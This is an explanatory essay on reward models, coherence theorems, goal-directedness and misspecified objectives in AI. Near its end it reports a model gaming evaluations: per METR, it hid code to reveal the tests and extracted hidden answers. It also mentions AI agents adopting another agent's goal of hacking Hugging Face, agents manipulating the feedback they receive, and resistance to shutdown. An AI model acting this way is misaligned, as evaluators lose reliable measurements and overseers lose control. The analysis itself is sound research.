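Von Neumann and Morgenstern also derived numbers from preferences, but they measured strength of preference with gambles. Bradley and Terry's formula measures it by how consistently people choose. Suppose two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, and 99% of people prefer the correct one. Their scores then differ by 4.6 points, although the mistake hardly matters. If people split evenly over whether an answer is dangerously wrong, the gap is zero. The scores also pool different people's judgements, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had found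 no basis for pooling different people's utilities.

The method works well in practice. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from comparisons over answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

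A reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those that people have compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = r(answer) − β × log( new probability of the answer / original probability )

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more likely loses 0.23 points. Lowering β lets the model move further from where it started to reach higher scores, including undeserved ones.

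### Rewards from checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so no reward model is needed. The computer compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used such rewards for R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every step of the right answers more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. If all 8 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American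 school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training.

This method is more like SNARC than Q-learning. It doesn't estimate how promising a half-finished answer is, so a mistake that the model later corrects gets the same credit as the correction. The method still works because the model writes a huge number of answers, and useless steps appear in wrong answers as well as right ones.

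It is less clear how much the model learns that is new, as the Qwen model trained on random rewards already suggested. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, when all the models were given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones trained on checkable rewards. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent without making many new ones possible. The result doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training on more varied tasks.

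### The Era of Experience dispute

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that AI is running out of useful human text, and that a system trained on human judgement cannot easily get beyond what people already know. They proposed agents that learn from a continuous stream of their own experience over months or years, with rewards grounded in the environment. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People can be part of the environment too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good provides a grounded reward, while an expert who compares two recipes on paper is prejudging the result.

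Their proposal would let a user state an aim, such as getting fitter. A network would then turn measurements into a reward for that aim and adjust the reward if the user was unhappy with the results. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, replied that this leaves the central problem unsolved, because an agent could also keep its reward high by misleading the user or controlling the feedback.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that large language models have no real goal. He said predicting the next word doesn't count, because a goal must concern the outside world and the prediction doesn't change that world. Without a goal, in his view, no action is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from while it works.

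Patel answered that imitation and reinforcement learning are compatible. A model that has learned from text can make sensible attempts at a hard problem, and without those it would almost never earn a first reward. For example, if R1-Zero had started with random weights, it would have had to find correct solutions by chance. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, added that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has provided most of that ability, and he compared training on text to a crude form of evolution.

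Sutton's argument is strong for a model trained only to predict text. The training text is fixed, so the model's predictions don't affect what it observes next, and it isn't an agent in the sense used here. The argument is weaker for a model trained on checkable rewards, particularly one that edits files and runs tests. Its actions change its environment, and whether the tests pass is a fact about the outside world. Such training already meets part of Silver and Sutton's demand for grounded rewards. It mostly lacks the continuous stream, because developers usually stop adjusting the model before they release it.

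A language model may still have a goal after its training ends. TD-Gammon also played its matches with fixed weights, but it is still natural to describe it as trying to win because it compared the available moves by their estimated chance of winning. A language model produces no such estimates that researchers can read, so they have to look for signs of a goal in its choices.

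## Whether capable systems act like utility maximisers

Some theorists think they can predict much of what researchers will find when they look for signs of a goal in a language model's choices. These theorists argue from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms that any sufficiently capable system will come to act as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its designers intended.

### Money pumps

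Suppose Anna's preferences ran in a circle, so that she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. She has a glass of milk and will pay a penny for any swap that gets her a drink she prefers. A trader can then take her money in this way:

1. He gives her coffee for the milk and a penny.
2. He gives her tea for the coffee and a penny.
3. He gives her milk for the tea and a penny.

Anna now has her milk back and is 3 pence poorer. She was happy with every swap, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than milk, and milk than tea.

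Anna has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, applied this idea to AI in 2007. If every system that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced systems won't follow them, then sufficiently advanced systems will act like maximisers. Levine describes a version in which systems that pay to end up back where they started become poorer, so over time competition may favour the ones that look like maximisers.

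People who accept the conclusion usually also expect capable systems to have instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and resisting shutdown, so it matters a good deal whether the first premise is true.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), checked the theorems people cite for that premise and argued that none of them contains it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent preferences. Neither their theorem nor Savage's refers to losses or exploitation.

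Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities. For example, someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60p for each of two £1 bets, one on each outcome. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. We can't infer from this loss whether her preferences are complete.

The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of above-zero probabilities to every possible circumstance. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

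A defender therefore needs a separate money pump for incomplete preferences. One could work on the patient who couldn't rank her treatments. She has a place on the long treatment with the extra month. The clinic offers her the short treatment instead, and since she has no preference between them, she may accept. It then offers her the long treatment without the extra month, and she may accept again, losing the month and gaining nothing in return.

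The patient can avoid this pump, because her preferences never require her to accept either offer. Thornley proposes that such an agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the patient had given up the long treatment with the extra month, she would refuse the long treatment without it and keep the short one.

He also argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X, the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and the only other option, Z, is worse than Y. Then Z is also worse than X, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that knew what offers were coming would have foreseen this and kept X. The argument depends on the agent having transitive strict preferences, knowing the offers in advance, and being able to reason backwards from them.

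A simpler policy is to swap only for something strictly better, but this can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the patient starts with the plain long treatment and could swap it for the short one, then swap that for the long treatment with the extra month. She refuses the first swap because the short treatment isn't strictly better, so she never gets the extra month.

Several readers objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that people may define the term as they like, but the argument about advanced AI still depends on a theorem that nobody has proved. He seems to be right. But Anna's three swaps cost her 3 pence, and we don't need a theorem to see that a system would be better off avoiding them.

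A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that an agent with incomplete preferences and a memory of its past choices may look from outside like an agent with complete ones. After thousands of decisions, it has turned down so many options that its policy leaves it little freedom, and a fixed ranking might describe its behaviour quite well. Another commenter pointed out that remembering every option turned down takes resources.

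One critic asked for an example of a powerful, useful system whose preferences are incomplete. Suggestions included a system that copies human values along with their gaps, and one that does nothing whenever a situation is too unlike its training. Both seem possible, but the exchange provided no evidence about which kind of system training tends to produce.

### Utility over outcomes or over histories

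Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades.

We can do the same for any behaviour by giving a utility of 1 to the complete history that a system actually produces and 0 to every other history. Any system, even a stone, then maximises its utility perfectly. So we can't predict anything from the fact that a system maximises some utility function until we say what the utility is about.

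*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) answers this objection by allowing only the final state to count. Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a study in one step, or stay where it is, and only its location at the end of the day matters. One robot always goes to the study, which is the best policy if the study has the highest value. Another stays wherever it starts. For that to be the best policy, the kitchen must be at least as good as the other two rooms, because a robot that starts there could move to either. The same reasoning applies to the hall and the study, so the only goal about the final room that explains this robot's behaviour is the trivial one that values all three equally.

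If we also allow a reward at each step, the second robot counts as a perfect maximiser because its behaviour is optimal under a reward for staying still. The theorem therefore applies only to behaviour aimed at an outcome well in the future. It doesn't cover chance or hidden information, though it extends to policies that are only approximately optimal.

In a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one reader objected that it assumes utilities over outcomes, when the hard part is to derive them from preferences. This is a fair criticism if the theorem is meant to show that advanced systems will have such utilities. The theorem is more useful for identifying which behaviour would count against a proposed goal, so that experiments can test whether a particular system maximises anything interesting.

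### Regulators and models

A second theoretical argument concerns what a capable system must know, and it comes from cybernetics. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator responds to the state of a system and tries to make the result vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

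H = −Σ p log₂ p

where each p is the probability of one result. Suppose a room is either at its target temperature or 4 degrees too cold, with equal probability, and a heater can add 4 degrees or nothing. If the heater comes on exactly when the room is cold, the result is always the target, and the entropy is 0. If the heater comes on at random, the room is on target half the time, 4 degrees too cold a quarter of the time and 4 degrees too warm a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits.

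Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that the best regulator follows a fixed rule instead of acting at random. Conant and Ashby counted that rule as a model of the system because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state. If a room is so well insulated that the weather never affects it, leaving the heater off is a perfect policy by the theorem's measure, the entropy of the results, even though the policy contains no information about the weather. The measure also ignores which result occurs, so a room that is always 10 degrees too cold has a perfect entropy of 0.

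Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a model as a set of estimates of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) in a Markov decision process. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see the state.
- The probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action. Every state is reachable from every other.
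- The agent takes a goal as an input and follows a fixed rule. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof relies on observing which of two incompatible goals an agent chooses. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an investigator wants to work out this number from the robot's choices alone. She tells it to push ten times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot first presses one of two buttons to show which it is attempting. When k is 2, "at most" has a 38% chance, so a good robot chooses "more than". When k is 3, "at most" has a 65% chance, so it switches. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the door opens about 3 times in 10.

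In general, the error in each estimated probability P is no larger than

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. A far less reliable agent, with δ = 0.9, has to reveal a model about as accurate if it can attempt goals of 1,001 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.01, again with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015. This is larger than P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

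Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. This seems to allow simple feedback controllers to work without one. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, if they did well on average.

The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table of memorised responses would also qualify. The theorem covers only fully visible environments, which is a serious limitation for robots and software agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partly visible environments and agents that act partly at random.

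Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current agents don't satisfy. Their theorem therefore supports a different prediction than the money-pump argument does. A system that can carry out many instructions must have learned a lot about how its environment works. But its goals come from outside, and the theorem doesn't imply that it has a lasting goal of its own.

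### Measuring goal-directedness

We can ask how much a proposed goal helps us predict what a system does, instead of asking whether the system has a goal. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

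Their main example is a mouse with cheese on either its left or its right. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Propose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Pick the policy from step 2 that best predicts the mouse, and work out the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices. Here that policy goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
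4. Subtract the same average for a pure guess, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse scores 0 if it moves at random or if its choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten independent choices at 80% add up to 1.93, well above the maximum of 0.69 for a single choice, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

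If the goal is unknown, the method can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The set has to exclude functions that reward whatever the system does. Otherwise any system that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score, just as a stone maximises a utility function that rewards its own history. Even with a sensible goal, a thermostat that never makes a mistake gets the highest score, because the measure captures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how far ahead the system plans or how many obstacles it can get round.

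In 2025 Tom Everitt, who worked on this measure, and several colleagues also tested how fully language models use their abilities when given a goal. Suppose separate tests of measuring and planning suggest that a model could build a tower 30 centimetres high, but it builds one of only 20 centimetres when asked for the tallest it can manage. The 10-centimetre shortfall then reflects a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and that encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. This is evidence that current models are not relentless maximisers, at least of the goals people set them.

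### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had set. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to each of 23 language models, asked which outcome it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers.

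They then fitted a utility to each outcome with a formula similar to the one behind reward models. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability by means of the bell curve. If x is 1 unit better on average and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

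The fit improved as models got larger. For the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a circle like Anna's. We'd expect 25% if a model chose at random within each pair, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of three preferences are circular. Larger models also rated gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

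These results go beyond what one would expect from a system that only repeats scattered opinions, but it is much less clear that they show a utility maximiser.

The forced choice can't reveal gaps in preferences, because a model with no preference still has to print a letter. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treat greater decisiveness in larger models as a sign of completeness. A better test, based on the example of the patient's extra month, would be to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. If it doesn't, the model has a gap in its preferences.

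A low rate of circular preferences is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had only learned from human writing how good each outcome sounds would rank the descriptions consistently without caring about any of the outcomes. The museum questions come closer to testing whether the ranking guides decisions, but the models only answered hypothetical questions and took no action.

Some of the most striking findings depend on a further calculation. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. When a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b becomes a tenfold exchange rate, because e^2.3 is about 10. Small errors in the fit can therefore change the exchange rate a lot. The same model may deny any such preference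 when asked directly, so the result depends heavily on the form of the question.

Choices over time even point toward incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other amount later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it tends to do for people. Suppose money delayed by t months is worth 1/(1 + t) of its face value:

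| | $1,000 in month 12 | $1,500 in month 13 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from today | 77 | 107 | $1,500 |
| Seen from month 12 | 1,000 | 750 | $1,000 |

Someone with these preferences is open to a money pump, because they will pay a small fee today to swap the $1,000 for the $1,500 and another in month 12 to swap back. A constant discount, like the one in a standard Markov decision process, never causes this reversal. Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis of discounting also excluded any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the published curves come from the more consistent models.

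### Steady errors and scattered errors

*Utility Engineering* averaged each model's answers over many samples, which hides the variation between them. A year later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of variation in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time.

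They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a total error of 9, but only the first errs consistently. The study's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

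Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but still much more incoherent.

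Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

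Part of the effect of size may be built into the measure. In the software task, a repair either passes a test or fails it. If a model passes with probability p, then

- the error is 1 − p
- the squared bias is (1 − p)²
- the variance is p(1 − p)

so the incoherence on that test is exactly p. A model that improves from never passing to passing half the time therefore goes from an incoherence of 0 to 0.5, simply because it now sometimes succeeds. Something similar could explain why larger models look less coherent on the hardest questions. It can't easily explain the comparison between long and short attempts, where accuracy hardly differed.

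Averaging E attempts reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value, as theory predicts. This helps with exam questions, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks with a clear right answer. They say that they saw no meaningful flaw in the goals these tasks set, and that bias could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. Scattered results also don't rule out a goal. A chess player who wants to win may lose in many different ways, and a poker player who follows the minimax policy deliberately acts at random.

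A later incident also counts against reading too much into the forecast. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after getting it from another AI agent rather than a person. We can't infer from one incident how common such behaviour is, but it shows that agents can hold to a harmful goal long enough to act on it together.

The two studies of language models are compatible. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Its average preferences are transitive and a utility function fits them well, but at least 30% of its individual answers go against the ranking they imply. Current models may well have preferences that are fairly consistent on average and still act on them unreliably, particularly in long tasks.

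### Maximiser and predictor

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is a rival to the utility maximiser as a formal description of an agent. It treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. Levine compares the two. In both, the agent has a model of a partly hidden environment and updates its beliefs as observations arrive.

The maximiser and the predictor differ first in how they update their beliefs. The maximiser uses Bayes's rule exactly, which can take an enormous amount of computation. The predictor chooses the best approximation from a simpler set of possible beliefs, so the two will sometimes reach different beliefs about the state of the world from the same evidence.

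The other difference is in their goals. The maximiser has a utility function, while the predictor has a goal distribution, g, which gives a high probability to the observations it is trying to bring about. For an animal that needs a body temperature of 37 degrees, g puts nearly all its probability there. Cold is then "surprising", and the animal acts to get warm. The predictor chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

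expected free energy = average of −log g(observation) − information gained

where the information gained is how much the agent expects its observations to reveal about the hidden state. If we define utility as log g, the first term is just minus the expected utility. So without the second term, the predictor would be an ordinary maximiser of a utility that depends only on observations.

The information term makes the two agents behave differently. Suppose a robot has one move left. It can stay in a room that is always warm, or enter a corridor that is warm if a boiler is working and cold if not. It gives the boiler a 50% chance of working. Its goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.6 to warm and 0.4 to cold.

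| | Average of −ln g | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Go to the corridor | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The maximiser stays in the room because the room is more likely to be warm and the maximiser can't use what it would learn about the boiler by leaving. The predictor values that information for its own sake, so it goes to the corridor. If g assigned 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, the room would score 0.11 and the corridor 0.51, and both agents would stay.

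If there were many moves left and the boiler mattered later, the maximiser might check on it too, provided it planned far enough ahead to see that the information would be useful. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. The two descriptions therefore differ most clearly when information is useless, or when it would become useful too far ahead for the agent to calculate.

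An old objection to active inference is that an agent that only minimised surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The standard answers are that a dark room may be surprising under the agent's goal distribution, and that the agent would learn nothing there. Both answers make it easier to fit the theory to whatever the agent does. A critic can also turn the robot back into a maximiser by adding a bonus for information to its utility, so the comparison is informative only if we fix the utility and the goal distribution before we watch the robot choose. An experiment could do that by giving a software agent a task, offering it facts that it cannot use before the task ends, and measuring how much it will give up to see them.

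## When the stated goal differs from the intended one

People often build systems to maximise a score, whether or not capable systems become maximisers by themselves. Wiener described the main danger of this in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore interfere with it at any time.

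Wiener's main evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel with tactics and weightings he had not chosen. Wiener denied that von Neumann's game theory described such machines. He argued that a complete theory exists for noughts and crosses but not for checkers, war or business, where a good player studies the record of a particular opponent. Nelson, for example, fought boldly because he knew how inexperienced the continental fleets were. If he had assumed perfect opponents, he would have fought a long and indecisive war. Wiener overstated the contrast with von Neumann's theory, because Samuel's program did use minimax look-ahead, though only for a few moves.

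Wiener's warning depends on feedback. People control a machine by watching its effects and correcting them, so an off switch is of little use if information about those effects arrives too late. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they can't sense their body's position. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

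The number of actions a machine takes between corrections matters more than the delay in hours. If a factory makes 1,000 unsaleable bottles a day and the owner checks the stock once a month, he finds 30,000 of them. A factory that ran 100 times faster would make that many in about seven hours.

Wiener's most serious case was a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose actions that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

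Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. This argument is less convincing because a slave has aims of his own before anyone enslaves him, and a machine need not have any prior aims.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In an extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

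This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines will develop wills of their own, but it doesn't deal with the bottle factory, which follows its instructions exactly. It also allows for subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's own instructions, and he may strongly dislike them. For example, Samuel's checkers program could have learned to give its pieces away if he had entered one number with the wrong sign.

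Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's view from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen objective is surely one of those shortcomings, so the two men disagreed less about what could go wrong than about how much it mattered. Wiener always limited his warning to machines that act faster than people can intervene.

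### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) extended a warning about certain machines to the whole field of AI. He criticised the standard model described in his textbook with Norvig, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He traced the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not ends, to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave it axioms. Early AI researchers needed a definition of intelligence and adopted this one, counting a machine as intelligent if its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives.

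Russell thinks the definition suits people because their objectives are their own. A machine is supposed to serve our objectives, which are in us and not in it. His argument has three steps:

1. Outside games and puzzles, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly.
2. The machine pursues the objective it was given, including any mistakes in it.
3. A more capable machine finds more ways to raise its score, including ways that harm people, and may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering.

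No step requires malice or consciousness. Levine gives the everyday example of a content recommendation system meant to benefit its users. If its developers measure benefit by time spent on the platform, content that leaves people angry, anxious or addicted can score well.

Mistakes can also enter at different stages of development. Levine imagines a tool that proves mathematical inequalities. It may correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended because nobody defined the task precisely enough. It may also pass most of its benchmark because most of the problems are short and follow templates, even though the mathematician needs it to prove one difficult lemma. Further testing won't reveal this if the test problems resemble the training problems.

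Russell's first step looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Language models learn a great deal about what people want from text, and one put in charge of a bottle factory would probably ask about demand without being told to. This prevents many of the failures that come from taking a request too literally, as happens with wishes in fairy tales. It doesn't solve the problem in training, where developers still adjust the model to increase a numerical reward. A model may be able to describe exactly what a programmer wanted and still earn more reward by passing the tests in some other way.

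### Why stronger optimisation makes a small error worse

Suppose Wiener's factory can sell at most 1,000 bottles a day at £1 each, and each bottle costs 20p to make. A program controls the factory and tries to maximise the number of bottles made. Up to 1,000 a day, each extra bottle adds 80p to the profit, so tests on a slow production line would show no conflict between making more bottles and making more profit. Beyond 1,000, each extra bottle goes unsold and reduces the profit by 20p. The daily profit falls from £800 at 1,000 bottles to £400 at 3,000 and zero at 5,000, and above that the factory loses money.

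A score can also be right about nearly everything and still fail under strong optimisation. Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and a scorer picks the best. An answer's true quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the scorer measures it exactly, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 happens to trick the scorer, which gives it 20 although it is worthless. The chance that none of the n answers does this is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n honest answers has an average quality of 10n/(n + 1). So

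average true quality = 0.999ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1)

average score = average true quality + 20 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

True quality is highest when the search covers about 30 answers. Searching further makes the result worse, even though the score keeps improving. The scorer doesn't change, but more searching turns its rare error into the usual result. It misjudges only about one answer in 1,000, so a spot check of 100 answers would miss the flaw nine times out of ten.

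Other kinds of error do less damage. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve and vary about as much as true quality, the best-scoring answer still gets better as n rises, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. Whether strong optimisation does harm therefore depends mostly on the scorer's worst errors, which are the hardest to find by sampling.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They then trained smaller ones to agree with it and optimised against those. When they chose the best of n answers, the true score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

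true score = d(a − bd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constant a reflects how well the small reward model works at first, and b how quickly its errors come to outweigh the gains. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, the true score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. It would return to its starting value at d = 4, but that takes about 24 million answers.

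Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can shift the model's answers much further than searching through finished ones can. Gao and colleagues found that the true score also rose and then fell with reinforcement learning, along a slightly different curve. Their experiment could not detect mistakes in the large reward model, so the problem is probably worse for real human aims.

### Reward hacking in language models

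Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to training against a compressed proxy for the true objective. The survey treats several other terms as roughly synonymous, including "goal misgeneralization", but goal misgeneralization is worth keeping separate because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

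In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had been rewarded correctly throughout training, but it had learned a different goal that happened to agree with the intended one there.

METR (2026) reported a case of reward hacking in June 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

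METR counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimated time horizon depended enormously on what METR did with these attempts:

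| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given in METR's summary |

The estimates differ so much partly because few tasks are long enough to affect them. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If those attempts count as successes, the model's success rate hardly drops as the tasks get longer, so the length at which it would fall to 50% has to be extrapolated far beyond the longest task. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Other benchmark results and the general trend suggested to METR that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

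A high rate of cheating doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a settled aim of getting high scores. METR notes that the wording of the task and surrounding instructions can affect the rate. A developer could test this by stating the forbidden strategies more clearly and measuring how much cheating remains. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

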